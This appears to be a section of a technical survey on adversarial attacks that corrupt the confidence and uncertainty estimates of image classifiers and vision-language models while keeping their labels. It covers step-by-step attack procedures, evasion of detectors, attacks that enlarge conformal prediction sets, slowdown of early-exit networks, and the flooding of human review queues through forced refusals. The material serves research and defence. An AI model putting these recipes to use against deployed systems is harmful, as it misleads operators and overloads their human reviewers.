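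Jang and colleagues tested the attack on two small convolutional networks, one for MNIST digits and one for German traffic signs. The mean probability of the original label fell from 0.926 to 0.400 on 5,000 digits and from 0.896 to 0.245 on 1,200 signs. The label changed on every image, so the attack does not preserve labels.

These averages are for the original label, whereas the classifier's confidence after the attack is the probability of the new label. That probability must be at least as high as the original label's, and the two cannot add up to more than 1, so the mean confidence after the attack was between 0.40 and 0.60 for the digits and between 0.245 and 0.755 for the signs. The classifier's confidence therefore fell too, but perhaps by much less than the original label's probability did. In the *BOSS* comparison, NewtonFool left about three-quarters of the digits correctly labelled,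 so that run probably stopped much earlier.

NewtonFool is also fast, because it needs the gradient for only one class. Jang and colleagues found it up to 49 times faster than DeepFool, a label-changing attack that examines every class at each step.

### Raising uncertainty without regard to the label

An attacker who only wants to make the classifier uncertain does not need to know or track any label. Ledda, Angioni and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Attacks Against Uncertainty Quantification*, wrote this goal as a search for the change δ, within the budget, that minimises:

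γ · U(x + δ)

U is any measure of uncertainty. Setting γ to 1 gives an over-confidence attack, which lowers the uncertainty, and setting it to −1 gives an under-confidence attack, which raises it. The paper implements only the over-confidence attack because it violates the system's integrity, as ordinary label-changing attacks do, whereas the under-confidence attack threatens the system's availability.

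The working version came in 2024, when Ledda and colleagues used entropy as the measure of uncertainty but minimised the cross-entropy to a uniform target instead of maximising the entropy directly. Both have the same optimum, and the cross-entropy avoids saturation. (One general formula in the 2024 paper has the directions of the two attacks reversed, but the formula for this loss is correct.)

The substitution may weaken the attack when the budget is too small to reach a uniform output. The uniform cross-entropy rewards the attacker for raising every near-zero class probability, even if this adds little entropy. With 1,000 classes, the attack could use much of its budget on such classes. An attacker might do better by starting with the cross-entropy and switching to the entropy once confidence is no longer close to 1.

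Ledda and colleagues ran the attack on 8,000 images from CIFAR-10 and 8,000 from ImageNet. All 23 of their networks had been adversarially trained, so they did not measure how far the attack would lower the confidence of an undefended network.

### Four attacks on calibration

Obadinma and colleagues did test undefended classifiers, and required every attack to preserve the predicted label. They compared four attacks:

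- The underconfidence attack minimises the gap between the two highest probabilities.
- The overconfidence attack minimises 1 − pₖ, where k is the predicted class.
- The maximum miscalibration attack, described earlier, uses the first attack on correct answers and the second on wrong ones.
- The random confidence attack picks a target between 1/K and 1 for each image and moves the confidence towards it. The resulting values look less extreme, but they carry little information about whether an answer is right.

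All four attacks work by the same procedure:

1. Propose a change to the image that stays within the budget.
2. Run the classifier on the changed image.
3. Keep the change if the loss is lower and the predicted label is still the original one. Otherwise discard it.
4. Stop when the loss is below 0.01, when a random attack reaches its target, or when the iterations run out.

The third step makes every attack label-preserving, so the accuracy stays the same.

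The query-only version uses Square Attack to propose changes to randomly placed square patches of the image. The attacker needs to see the probabilities, because they cannot tell from the label alone whether the loss has fallen. Square Attack normally starts with a pattern over the whole image, but Obadinma and colleagues omitted this step because it tended to change the label. They allowed 1,000 iterations and a change of 0.05 to each pixel value, or about 13 brightness levels out of 255, compared with the 8 levels that Ledda and colleagues allowed on CIFAR-10.

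The full-access version uses ten steps of projected gradient descent with the same budget. Full steps often changed the label, so the procedure discarded them and made little progress. The researchers therefore applied only part of each step, apparently about 5% for the underconfidence attack.

The experiments used ResNet-50, a convolutional network, and ViT-B/16, a vision transformer. Both were trained first on ImageNet and then on one of three data sets: CIFAR-100, Caltech-101 (101 object classes), or the German traffic signs (43 classes). Each attack ran on 500 test images, and the results are averages over three versions of each model. The next table gives the query-only results for ResNet-50 on CIFAR-100, where accuracy was 0.881 throughout.

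| Attack | Mean confidence | ECE | KS error | Median queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.916 | 0.052 | 0.035 | – |
| Underconfidence | 0.465 | 0.540 | 0.479 | 43 |
| Overconfidence | 0.996 | 0.124 | 0.124 | 1 |
| Maximum miscalibration | 0.502 | 0.606 | 0.497 | 42 |
| Random confidence | 0.514 | 0.558 | 0.461 | 43 |

The underconfidence attack raised the ECE almost as much as the maximum miscalibration attack, without needing the correct labels. The overconfidence attack did much less harm because the classifier was already very confident and usually right. It lowered the ECE on four of the six combinations of model and data set, because those classifiers had been somewhat underconfident before the attack.

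### Why the ECE is larger than the gap in the averages

After the underconfidence attack, accuracy was 0.881 and mean confidence was 0.465, a difference of 0.416, but the ECE was 0.540. Some bins must have been overconfident, because the ECE adds their gaps to those of the underconfident bins, while the overall difference subtracts them. Since the two sets of gaps add up to 0.540 and differ by 0.416, the underconfident bins contributed 0.478 to the ECE and the overconfident bins 0.062.

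The KS error helps to locate the overconfident answers. Its running total starts with the least confident answers, peaks at 0.479 and must end at 0.416. It can fall after the peak only if the answers that were most confident after the attack are overconfident as a group. This group must also have been right less often than the rest. The attack therefore damaged the ranking of answers by confidence as well as the calibration, even though it applied the same loss to right and wrong answers.

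This may be a side effect of stopping the attack when the top two classes tie. A wrong answer often starts with most of the probability split almost evenly between two classes, so the attack can end with each near 0.5. A confident correct answer may lose probability to many classes before one catches up, which would leave its confidence lower. Obadinma and colleagues do not report confidence separately for right and wrong answers, so this explanation is a guess.

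### Results across data sets and levels of access

The following table gives the results of the underconfidence attack for all six combinations. The median query counts are for the query-only version.

| Data set and model | Accuracy | Confidence before | Confidence after, query-only | Confidence after, full access | ECE before | ECE after, query-only | ECE after, full access | Median queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
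| CIFAR-100, ResNet-50 | 0.881 | 0.916 | 0.465 | 0.747 | 0.052 | 0.540 | 0.213 | 43 |
| CIFAR-100, ViT | 0.935 | 0.882 | 0.404 | 0.671 | 0.064 | 0.572 | 0.277 | 62 |
| Caltech-101, ResNet-50 | 0.966 | 0.936 | 0.605 | 0.599 | 0.035 | 0.361 | 0.388 | 260 |
| Caltech-101, ViT | 0.961 | 0.825 | 0.536 | 0.472 | 0.137 | 0.426 | 0.489 | 274 |
| Traffic signs, ResNet-50 | 0.972 | 0.980 | 0.591 | 0.752 | 0.019 | 0.396 | 0.233 | 103 |
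| Traffic signs, ViT | 0.947 | 0.922 | 0.498 | 0.641 | 0.040 | 0.459 | 0.321 | 88 |

Confidence fell substantially in every case. A run that meets the stopping rule must end with a confidence below 0.505, because the two highest probabilities differ by less than 0.01 and cannot add up to more than 1. The query-only averages for Caltech-101 and for ResNet-50 on traffic signs are above 0.505, so the attack did not meet the stopping rule on every image in those two tests.

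Full access gave the attacker no advantage on CIFAR-100 or the traffic signs, which is surprising because an attacker with the weights could also run the query-only attack. Obadinma and colleagues attribute this to how they modified projected gradient descent to preserve the label, since the updates that most affect confidence are also the most likely to change the label. The full-access attack also ran for only 10 steps, while the query-only attack ran for up to 1,000 iterations. Its weaker results on four of the six combinations therefore apply to this version of the attack, and a better-designed one would probably lower confidence further. On Caltech-101, even this version did slightly better than the query-only attack.

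A larger budget made little difference to the query-only underconfidence attack on ResNet-50 with CIFAR-100, probably because a small budget already brought most images to a tie. For the maximum miscalibration attack on CIFAR-100, miscalibration levelled off at around 500 iterations, and ResNet-50 was already badly miscalibrated after 100.

Obadinma and colleagues repeated the query-only tests with a limit of 5 on the L2 norm instead of a limit on each pixel value. The mean confidence of ResNet-50 fell to 0.566 on CIFAR-100 but stayed at 0.810 on Caltech-101. These weaker results don't show that the L2 version is a worse method, because its budget was much tighter than the per-pixel one. All the images had been enlarged to 224 × 224 pixels, or 150,528 values across three color channels, so an L2 change of 5 spread evenly would change each value by only about 3 brightness levels.

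### Lowering confidence takes fewer queries than raising it

Obadinma and colleagues chose images with a confidence within one percentage point of 80% or 90% and counted the queries needed to lower or raise it by ten points. Lowering took fewer queries for both ResNet-50 and ViT on all three data sets. For CIFAR-100 images starting near 80%, lowering ResNet-50's confidence took an average of 6.5 queries and raising it took 9.8. For ViT, the averages were 8.8 and 55.8.

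Part of the difference comes from the softmax. With the other logits fixed, lowering a confidence of 0.8 to 0.7 requires reducing the predicted class's logit by 0.54, while raising it to 0.9 requires increasing that logit by 0.81. The second change is 1.5 times as large, which matches the ratio of queries for ResNet-50 on CIFAR-100 but is much smaller than the ratio of 6.3 for ViT. The test at 90% is less fair, because adding ten points would require a confidence of exactly 1, which a softmax can only approach.

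### Model size and transfer between models

On CIFAR-100, Obadinma and colleagues also tested smaller and larger networks of the same kinds, as well as four sizes of Swin, another vision transformer. The query-only underconfidence attack lowered mean confidence by 0.41 to 0.48 on all nine models. It generally needed more queries on larger models, and the median rose from 35 for the smallest ResNet to 48 for the largest. Class balance in the training data had a clearer effect than model size, as models trained on very unequal numbers of images per class were easier to miscalibrate.

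The researchers also tested an attack through a substitute model. They altered CIFAR-100 images to attack ViT, then ran ResNet-50 on them. Images made with only query access to ViT lowered ResNet-50's mean confidence from 0.916 to 0.780, while a direct query-only attack on ResNet-50 lowered it to 0.465. Images made with full access to ViT lowered it to 0.729, slightly below the 0.747 from a direct full-access attack.

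Transfer therefore weakened the query-only attack considerably but not the full-access one. However, the procedure preserves only ViT's labels, so the altered images may have changed some of ResNet-50's labels. This could have made the full-access images more effective after transfer. Obadinma and colleagues do not give ResNet-50's accuracy on them, so it isn't clear how often its labels changed.

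### Detecting the altered images

An operator might try to detect altered images before acting on the classifier's confidence. Obadinma and colleagues tested three detectors, each trained to separate attacked images from unaltered ones. Local intrinsic dimensionality measures how an image's internal representations relate to those of its neighbours. Mahalanobis distance measures how far an image's representation is from the typical one for the nearest class. SpectralDefense checks the image's spatial frequencies for unusual patterns.

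The table compares ordinary label-changing attacks on ResNet-50 with the underconfidence attack. As in the earlier tests of ambiguity detection, a score of 0.5 means chance and 1 means perfect separation.

| Data set and detector | Ordinary, query-only | Underconfidence, query-only | Ordinary, full access | Underconfidence, full access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, local dimensionality | 0.901 | 0.542 | 0.937 | 0.645 |
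| CIFAR-100, Mahalanobis | 0.998 | 0.902 | 0.993 | 0.831 |
| CIFAR-100, SpectralDefense | 1.000 | 0.705 | 1.000 | 0.749 |
| Caltech-101, local dimensionality | 0.702 | 0.625 | 0.848 | 0.536 |
| Caltech-101, Mahalanobis | 0.889 | 0.819 | 0.916 | 0.601 |
| Caltech-101, SpectralDefense | 0.980 | 0.591 | 0.934 | 0.678 |
| Traffic signs, local dimensionality | 0.863 | 0.714 | 0.957 | 0.888 |
| Traffic signs, Mahalanobis | 0.955 | 0.837 | 1.000 | 0.946 |
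| Traffic signs, SpectralDefense | 0.991 | 0.830 | 0.994 | 0.948 |

All the detectors did worse against the underconfidence attack, probably because an image changes less inside the network when it stays on the same side of the decision boundary. But some were still useful, scoring about 0.95 against full-access attacks on traffic signs.

When attacks are rare, even a fairly accurate detector may raise mostly false alarms. On CIFAR-100, the Mahalanobis detector classified 80.5% of images correctly under the query-only underconfidence attack. If it were equally accurate on attacked and unaltered images, and 1% of incoming images were attacked, a batch of 1,000 would contain 10 attacked images and 990 unaltered ones. The detector would flag about 8 of the attacked images and 193 of the unaltered ones, so only about 4% of its alarms would be correct.

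Checking which parts of an image the classifier relies on is unlikely to help either. Obadinma and colleagues compared heat maps of the most influential regions before and after the attacks and saw little or no change, although they judged this by eye on selected images.

### A 2026 test on vision-language models

A vision-language model takes an image and a question and writes an answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Its "confidence" here means any score that a system uses to judge whether the answer is right, whether computed from the token probabilities or from the network's internal state. *Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer* (Khanmohammadi, Miahi and colleagues, 2026) tests whether an attacker can alter the image to change this score without changing the answer.

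The attacks targeted four models with 2 to 12 billion parameters, using questions from three standard collections. Each pairing of model and collection used 1,000 questions, half of which the model had answered correctly. The seven confidence measures tested included token probabilities, small classifiers trained on the model's internal state, and combinations of several scores.

The attacker has full access and may change each pixel value by up to 8/255. For each question, projected gradient descent searches for one image that lowers the confidence as far as possible and another that raises it. The search may pass through images that change the answer, but it returns the best one that doesn't. The procedure of Obadinma and colleagues is more restrictive because it immediately discards every proposal that changes the label. Khanmohammadi and colleagues then saved the result as an ordinary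 8-bit image and had the model answer the question again to check that the answer matched the original character for character. They excluded questions where the answer changed, at most 1.3% of any set.

They measured the damage by the AUROC, the probability that a random correct answer has higher confidence than a random wrong one. Before the attack, the median AUROC over the seven scores was between 0.72 and 0.83, depending on the model and collection. An attacker who knew which answers were correct, and so could lower confidence in those and raise it in the others, brought every median below 0.09, which means wrong answers nearly always had higher confidence than correct ones. Of the 84 combinations of model, collection and score, only one stayed above 0.5, at 0.520.

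A real attacker would seldom know which answers are correct. Khanmohammadi and colleagues therefore also tested an attacker who lowers the model's confidence where it was originally high and raises it where it was low. If this reversed the original ranking exactly, an AUROC of 0.80 would become 0.20. In their tests, the AUROC fell to between 0.26 and 0.46. They tested this attacker on only two of the seven scores, because the others lacked a separate set of questions for deciding what counted as high or low.

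Keeping the answer the same fixes only which token is most probable at each position, so the attack might work by changing the probabilities of the others. To test this, the researchers also required the full set of token probabilities at every position to stay within a Kullback–Leibler divergence of 0.2 nats of the original. (This divergence is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical.) The attack kept 62% of its effect. The limit is fairly loose, since with two possible tokens it would let a probability of 0.90 fall below 0.70. But the result suggests that much of the effect doesn't depend on large changes to the output. An ordinary image classifier has no equivalent weakness, because fixing all its output probabilities also fixes its confidence.

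The AUROC results combine lowered confidence in correct answers with raised confidence in wrong ones, so they don't show how much damage an attacker could do by lowering confidence alone. The attacker also needs the model's weights and has to run a separate search for each image. Khanmohammadi and colleagues also took confidence scores from a second, independently trained model that checked the first one's answers. These scores stayed reliable when the attacker had no access to the second model, became less reliable when the attacker could query it, and did as badly as the internal scores when the attacker had its gradients.

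## Tests on uncertainty estimates and on systems that act on them

Operators use a classifier's confidence to decide which answers to accept, when to stop computing and which images a person should check. Researchers have attacked each of these decisions, as well as methods that estimate uncertainty more elaborately than a single softmax, such as ensembles and Bayesian networks.

### The Attack on Confidence Estimation

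A selective classifier works well when its correct answers have higher confidence than its wrong ones. Galil and El-Yaniv (2021), in *Disrupting Deep Uncertainty Estimation Without Harming Accuracy*, designed the Attack on Confidence Estimation (ACE) to reverse that order. It lowers confidence in correct answers, raises it in wrong ones and keeps every label. For each image, the attack works as follows:

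1. Compute the gradient of the confidence in the predicted label, and keep only its sign for each pixel value.
2. If the answer is correct, change every value by ε in the direction that lowers the confidence. If it is wrong, change every value in the opposite direction.
3. Run the classifier on the result, and keep the new image if the label is the same.
4. If the label has changed, halve ε and try again, up to 15 times. If every attempt changes the label, leave the image as it was.

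The attack needs only one gradient per image, so it is much cheaper than projected gradient descent.

Galil and El-Yaniv attacked five networks on the 50,000 ImageNet validation images. In the attacks with full access to the network, they allowed changes of 0.00005, 0.0005 or 0.005 to each pixel value, on a scale from 0 to 1. The table gives the area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC), which is lower when the ranking is better. The last column gives the worst possible AURC, calculated from the error rate.

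| Network | Error rate | AURC before | ε = 0.00005 | ε = 0.0005 | ε = 0.005 | Worst possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 24.0% | 0.070 | 0.086 | 0.269 | 0.555 | 0.582 |
| EfficientNetB0 | 22.3% | 0.069 | 0.081 | 0.292 | 0.553 | 0.558 |
| MobileNetV2 | 28.2% | 0.090 | 0.112 | 0.377 | 0.625 | 0.638 |
| DenseNet161 | 22.9% | 0.067 | 0.083 | 0.261 | 0.522 | 0.566 |
| VGG16 | 26.5% | 0.081 | 0.103 | 0.362 | 0.572 | 0.617 |

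Ranking answers at random would give an AURC equal to the error rate, so a budget of 0.0005 made all five rankings worse than random. The worst possible ranking puts every wrong answer first. With an error rate e, all accepted answers are then wrong up to a coverage of e, and a share e/c of them are wrong at any larger coverage c. Averaging over all coverages gives a maximum AURC of e(1 − ln e). At a budget of 0.005, ACE came within 8% of this maximum on every network. If an operator had accepted only the 20% of EfficientNetB0's answers with the highest confidence, almost all of them would have been wrong.

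Galil and El-Yaniv reported the negative log-likelihood, which is the average of −ln p for the true-label confidence p, and a Brier score that sums the squared errors over all classes. They did not report the expected calibration error. With the largest full-access budget, the negative log-likelihood on ResNet50 rose from 0.963 to 3.237 and the Brier score from 0.336 to 0.718. Most of the increase in negative log-likelihood probably came from the wrong answers. If every correct answer had ended at a confidence of 0.5, they would account for only about 0.53 of the 3.237.

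The budgets are small. A change of 0.005 is 1.3 brightness levels out of 255, and the halving reduced the average change to about half a level. An ordinary 8-bit image file stores whole levels, so rounding would erase a change of 0.0005, or 0.13 levels. The two smaller budgets are therefore realistic only for an attacker who can alter the pixel values after the system has decoded the file.

ACE also works without the target's weights. Galil and El-Yaniv computed the gradients on ten substitute ResNet50 networks and queried the target only for its labels. With a budget of 0.005, the AURC rose to 0.437 when the target was another ResNet50, probably because the substitutes had the same architecture. For the other four networks, it rose to between 0.185 and 0.237, so their confidence rankings were still better than random. With a budget of 0.05, or about 13 brightness levels, all five rankings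 were worse than random.

A larger budget did not always do more harm. VGG16's selective risk was higher at a budget of 0.005 than at 0.05 when it made predictions for more than 60% of the images. Galil and El-Yaniv suggest that a single large step may overshoot, and that several small steps would fix this.

The main weakness of ACE is that the attacker must know which answers are correct, though another accurate model could supply good guesses. The attacker could also ignore correctness and use the label to decide whether to raise or lower confidence. In one scenario from Galil and El-Yaniv, someone who wants to bankrupt a lender raises the model's confidence in approvals and lowers its confidence in refusals. The lender monitors the model's accuracy and sees no change. An attacker who doesn't know which answers are correct can still reduce coverage by lowering confidence on every image.

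### Ensembles, dropout and built-in rejection

Galil and El-Yaniv also attacked three alternatives to a single network's confidence. A deep ensemble averages the probabilities from several separately trained networks. Monte Carlo dropout runs one network many times, randomly switching off some of its units on each run, and measures the entropy of the average output. SelectiveNet has an extra output, trained along with the classifier, that is used to accept or reject the classifier's answer.

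Ensembles helped only against small changes. When the attacker had full access and a budget of 0.0005, the AURC was 0.269 for one ResNet50, 0.177 for an ensemble of three and 0.134 for an ensemble of ten. At a budget of 0.005, the ensemble of ten reached 0.511, close to the single network's 0.555.

Dropout gave little protection against a full-access attack, whether uncertainty was measured by the dropout entropy or by the variance between runs. On MobileNetV2 with 30 runs and entropy as the measure, the AURC rose from 0.095 to 0.623 when the attack lowered or raised the ordinary softmax confidence, computed with dropout switched off. It rose to 0.588 when the attack targeted the entropy itself. With variance as the measure, attacking the softmax confidence again did more damage (0.624) than attacking the variance directly (0.453). An attacker therefore may not need to know which uncertainty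 measure the operator uses. Galil and El-Yaniv speculate that the softmax is a better target because it depends more directly on how far the image is from the decision boundary.

On CIFAR-10, a SelectiveNet built on ResNet18 answered 64.8% of the images and got 0.12% of those wrong. An attack with a budget of 0.005 raised the error rate among the answers to 7.96% at the same coverage. Without any rejection, the network would have been wrong on 5.17% of all images, so under attack the operator would have had a lower error rate by accepting everything. If every wrong answer were among the accepted 64.8%, the error rate would be 5.17/64.8, or 7.98%. The attack therefore got nearly every error accepted, and almost all the rejected images were ones the network had classified correctly.

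In 2023, Ledda and colleagues reached a different conclusion about ensembles, calling them the least robust of the methods they tested. Their attacks only lowered uncertainty, and the most effective one pushed the average prediction towards the class that was already most probable. On CIFAR-10, with a budget of 8/255, the attacks reduced the variance between the five networks of an ensemble to about 10⁻⁶, compared with about 10⁻⁴ for dropout.

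The two studies measured different things. AURC measures the ranking, and a very low variance on every image does not necessarily worsen it. Ledda and colleagues also ran 150 small steps, while ACE takes one large step. Both studies suggest that larger ensembles are harder to attack, though Ledda and colleagues stated this only as an expectation.

Raising confidence on some images can also cause a system to reject others. Ledda and colleagues mixed 600 CIFAR-10 images with 900 CIFAR-100 images, which their networks had not been trained to recognise, and perturbed the CIFAR-100 images to raise the networks' confidence. With large enough perturbations, the networks rejected CIFAR-10 images before CIFAR-100 images. A system that always sends the 10% of images it is least certain about to a person would then send unaltered images.

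### Dirichlet and Bayesian models

A Dirichlet-based model outputs a distribution over possible lists of class probabilities instead of one list. It gives each class k a positive number αₖ, and the average probability of the class is αₖ/α₀, where α₀ is the sum over all the classes. A larger α₀ means a narrower distribution. With two classes, the values (90, 10) and (9, 1) both give the first class an average probability of 0.9, but the standard deviation of its probability is 0.03 for (90, 10) and 0.09 for (9, 1). An attacker who turned the first output into the second would leave the label and the average probabilities unchanged but widen the distribution, as if the image were less like the training data.

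In *Evaluating Robustness of Predictive Uncertainty Estimation*, Kopetzki, Charpentier and colleagues (2020) made such models assign low confidence to images like the training data and high confidence to out-of-distribution images. They concluded that, with standard training, the uncertainty estimates are not a robust way to identify correct answers or to detect images altered to cause a wrong label. This work came before ACE, and Galil and El-Yaniv acknowledge it as a similar attack in the NeurIPS version of their paper.

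*Evasion Attacks Against Bayesian Predictive Models* (2025) tested attacks on a Bayesian neural network, which learns a range of plausible values for each weight. The attacks raised the entropy of its predictions on MNIST digits, its training data, and lowered it on notMNIST, a set of unfamiliar images. Before the attack, accepting only low-entropy images gave high accuracy because most of them were digits. Afterwards, accuracy dropped sharply at every entropy threshold. Raising the entropy on digits was easier than lowering it on the unfamiliar images.

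*Towards Calibration Enhanced Network by Inverse Adversarial Attack* (2025) concluded the opposite, that overconfidence is easier to cause than underconfidence. The conflict is mostly one of definition. The study caused overconfidence with an ordinary label-changing attack, which makes the classifier wrong while its confidence stays high, and compared this with an attack that lowers the highest probability. The label-changing attack doesn't need to raise confidence to make the classifier overconfident. In the calibration attacks described earlier, which had to keep the label, lowering confidence took fewer queries than raising it.

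### Enlarging conformal prediction sets

Conformal prediction gives a set of labels instead of one. In the simplest version, the operator uses labelled calibration images to choose a threshold, and the set contains every class whose predicted probability is at or above it. The set contains the correct label with a probability of at least 1 − α, for an α that the operator chooses. Researchers call this probability coverage, but they also use that term for a different quantity, the share of images that a selective classifier answers. The guarantee assumes that the calibration images and the new images come from the same source, and an attack violates this assumption.

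Attackers usually try to remove the correct label from the set, according to *Robust Yet Efficient Conformal Prediction Sets* (2024). Jeary, Hosseini and colleagues write in *Verifiably Robust Conformal Prediction* (2024) that attacks often cause a significant loss of coverage. An attacker can instead leave the correct label in the set and add wrong ones, which an operator who checked only coverage would not notice. With a threshold of 0.04, the set for the handwritten 7 in the earlier example contains two labels, the 7 at 0.906 and the 1 at 0.045. When the logit for the 7 drops to 2.1, the other eight digits rise to 0.042 each and the set contains all ten. That set must include the correct label, but it gives the user no information. *Trustworthy AI Must Account for Interactions* (2025) also describes attacks that could maintain coverage but greatly enlarge the sets.

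*Enhancing Adversarial Robustness with Conformal Prediction* (2025) presents an attack of this type, the Optimal Size Attack, for an attacker who doesn't know the threshold. The attack uses the correct label's score in place of the threshold and maximises a smoothed count of the classes that score higher. Any set that includes the correct label must also include these classes, so raising the count enlarges the set at any threshold that still covers the correct label. The attack needs the correct label and does not preserve the prediction, since the correct label is no longer the top prediction once another class scores above it.

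Studies disagree about whether adversarial training makes the prediction sets larger or smaller. *The Pitfalls and Promise of Conformal Inference Under Adversarial Attacks* (2024) found that TRADES and MART, two refinements of adversarial training, improved accuracy under attack but often enlarged the sets. *Ensuring Calibration Robustness in Split Conformal Prediction Under Adversarial Attacks* (2025) reports that adversarial training shrinks the sets by increasing the entropy of the output. Higher entropy can have this effect because the operator fits the threshold to the network; at a fixed threshold, it would put more classes in the set. When an overconfident network is wrong, it gives the correct label almost no probability, so the threshold has to be very low to include that label. A less confident network allows a higher threshold, which can exclude more wrong labels.

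### Slowing down early-exit networks

Some networks use confidence to save computation. An early-exit network has small classifiers, called exits, attached at several depths. The network stops at the first exit whose prediction has high enough confidence or low enough entropy, so only hard images go through every layer.

Hong, Kaya and colleagues (2020), in *A Panda?*, showed that an attacker can remove most of these savings. Their attack, DeepSloth, uses projected gradient descent to push the output at every exit towards equal probabilities, minimising the cross-entropy to a uniform target, described earlier, summed over the exits. The main tests allowed each pixel value to change by up to 0.03, or about 8 brightness levels.

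They measured savings by "efficacy", the area under a curve showing the share of images that have left the network at each fraction of its full computation. Efficacy is roughly the average share of computation saved, so it would be 0.75 if every image left after a quarter of the computation. The table gives results with exit thresholds at which the network loses at most 5% of its accuracy. Tiny ImageNet is a reduced version of ImageNet.

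| Network | Data set | Efficacy before | Efficacy after | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSDNet | CIFAR-10 | 0.89 | 0.06 | 85% | 17% |
| MSDNet | Tiny ImageNet | 0.64 | 0.06 | 55% | 7% |
| VGG-16 | CIFAR-10 | 0.77 | 0.01 | 88% | 13% |
| VGG-16 | Tiny ImageNet | 0.39 | 0.00 | 57% | 2% |
| MobileNet | CIFAR-10 | 0.83 | 0.01 | 87% | 12% |
| MobileNet | Tiny ImageNet | 0.42 | 0.02 | 57% | 6% |

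The standard attack also destroyed accuracy, which would make it easy to notice, so Hong and colleagues tried a target that slightly favoured the correct label. On VGG-16 with CIFAR-10, accuracy stayed at 81% and efficacy still fell to 0.02. The slowdown doesn't depend on causing errors, and ordinary label-changing attacks often had the opposite effect. One raised MobileNet's efficacy on CIFAR-10 from 0.83 to 0.93, because the early exits became confident in the wrong label.

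The attacker does more computation to make a perturbation than the victim wastes on one image, so the attack makes little sense if wasted computation is the only harm. It makes more sense when the network is split between a small device and a remote server. Hong and colleagues put everything up to the first exit of MSDNet on the device, which sends an image to the server only if that exit is not confident enough. The attack increased the share of CIFAR-10 images sent from 5% to 96%, and the average delay from 0.5 to about 11 milliseconds. On Tiny ImageNet, the device already sent 67% of the images, so the average delay rose only from 7.4 to about 11 milliseconds. Each perturbation took the attacker about 2 milliseconds on a fast graphics processor.

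An attacker can also compute one perturbation in advance and add it to every image, but this is much weaker. On CIFAR-10, it reduced VGG-16's efficacy from 0.77 to 0.62 and MSDNet's from 0.89 to 0.85. Making perturbations on a substitute model gave mixed results. Those made on MSDNet lowered VGG-16's efficacy to 0.63, but those made on VGG-16 lowered MSDNet's only to 0.87. A substitute trained on CIFAR-100 instead was as effective against VGG-16 as MSDNet was. These weaker attacks would raise an operator's costs but leave most of the savings.

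### The dispute over abstention

Many researchers treat abstention as a defence. If an attacker alters a traffic sign, a car that hands control to its driver is safer than one that misreads the sign. Several studies of robustness therefore count it as a success when a classifier rejects an altered image, however small the alteration, even though these rejections help an attacker who wants the classifier to abstain.

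Chen, Raghuram and colleagues (2023) show in *Stratified Adversarial Robustness with Rejection* that the usual measure, which counts either classifying an altered image correctly or rejecting it as a success, can be misleading. They tested CCAT, a method that trains a classifier to be unsure near perturbed images, on MNIST with a budget of 0.4. The classifier rejected only 1.82% of unaltered digits and scored 75.5% on the usual measure. But for 99.3% of the digits, some change of at most 0.02 to each pixel value made it refuse to answer.

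Their alternative is to charge for rejection according to the size of the change. If r is the size of the perturbation and ε the budget, the step loss is 1 for rejecting any image with r up to a chosen fraction of ε, and 0 beyond that. The ramp loss falls gradually:

loss = (1 − r/ε)ᵗ

With t = 2, the loss is 1 for rejecting an unaltered image, 0.56 for rejecting one altered by a quarter of the budget, and 0.25 for rejecting one altered by half the budget. The loss for a wrong answer is always 1. The total robust loss is the average over images of the highest loss that an attacker can cause on each.

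Consistent prediction-based rejection (CPR) is a proposed defence that uses an adversarially trained classifier. It searches a small neighbourhood of each incoming image with projected gradient descent. If it finds a point that the classifier labels differently, it rejects the image. Otherwise it accepts the prediction.

In an example of the theory behind CPR, which assumes an exact search, a classifier labels every clean image correctly and each image lies at least 0.75ε from the decision boundary. An attacker with budget ε may still push some images across the boundary. If the system rejects everything within 0.25ε of the boundary, a change of up to 0.5ε cannot bring a clean image into that zone, so the system still answers correctly. To get a wrong answer accepted, the attacker has to push an image through the zone and out the other side, which takes a change of at least ε.

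The next table compares three methods by total robust loss. The budget was 0.3 on MNIST and 8/255 on CIFAR-10. "Threshold" means an adversarially trained classifier that rejects low-confidence answers.

| Data set and method | Only rejecting unaltered images costs | Rejecting changes up to 5% of ε also costs | Up to 10% of ε | Ramp, t = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, threshold | 0.084 | 0.085 | 0.085 | 0.097 |
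| MNIST, CCAT | 0.168 | 0.926 | 1.000 | 0.945 |
| MNIST, CPR | 0.039 | 0.039 | 0.040 | 0.133 |
| CIFAR-10, threshold | 0.500 | 0.501 | 0.501 | 0.507 |
| CIFAR-10, CCAT | 0.723 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.984 |
| CIFAR-10, CPR | 0.433 | 0.433 | 0.433 | 0.443 |

CCAT's loss on CIFAR-10 reached its maximum as soon as the loss counted rejections of images with tiny changes, where 5% of the attack's perturbation budget is 0.4 brightness levels. CPR had the lowest loss except on MNIST with the ramp loss, where it tended to reject images with large changes that the other classifier could label correctly. An attacker could still cause an outcome that the loss penalizes on more than 40% of the CIFAR-10 images with CPR.

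These losses don't measure protection against forced refusals very well. The ramp gives no penalty for refusing an image changed by the full budget, and the step losses in the table give none for any change above 10% of it. An attacker who wants refusals has no reason to stop at small changes. A stricter count would treat every refusal within the budget as a failure, and in Chen and colleagues' curves, CPR's performance drops as the count approaches that standard. The scheme suits an operator who worries about needless caution on nearly clean images, but it is little help to one whose reviewers are the target.

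An attack that lowered the base classifier's confidence was usually the most effective way to force a refusal, even though CPR checks for consistent labels rather than using a confidence threshold. This makes sense because a low-confidence image is usually close to the decision boundary, where the search can easily find a different label.

### The load on human reviewers

Forced refusals add to a review team's workload. If a system classifies 10,000 images a day and rejects 3% of them, 300 go to human reviewers. Suppose an attacker alters 500 of the 10,000 images and the system rejects them all. It still rejects 3% of the other 9,500, or 285, so the total is 785. At two minutes per review, the daily work rises from 10 hours to just over 26.

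With N images a day, a normal rejection rate r, a share a of images attacked and a share s of those rejected, the number of reviews is:

N[r + a(s − r)]

If only 80% of the attacked images are rejected, the total is still 685. A team that can handle 400 images a day has room for 100 more than usual. About 103 successfully attacked images, or 1% of the traffic, would fill that room.

When the team can't keep up, images that need human review have to wait. If the team reviews 400 of the 785 images in random order, it reaches only about 145 of the 285 that the system would have rejected anyway. The other 140 go unreviewed that day. Accepting more answers automatically would shorten the queue but also let through some of the errors that the threshold was meant to catch.

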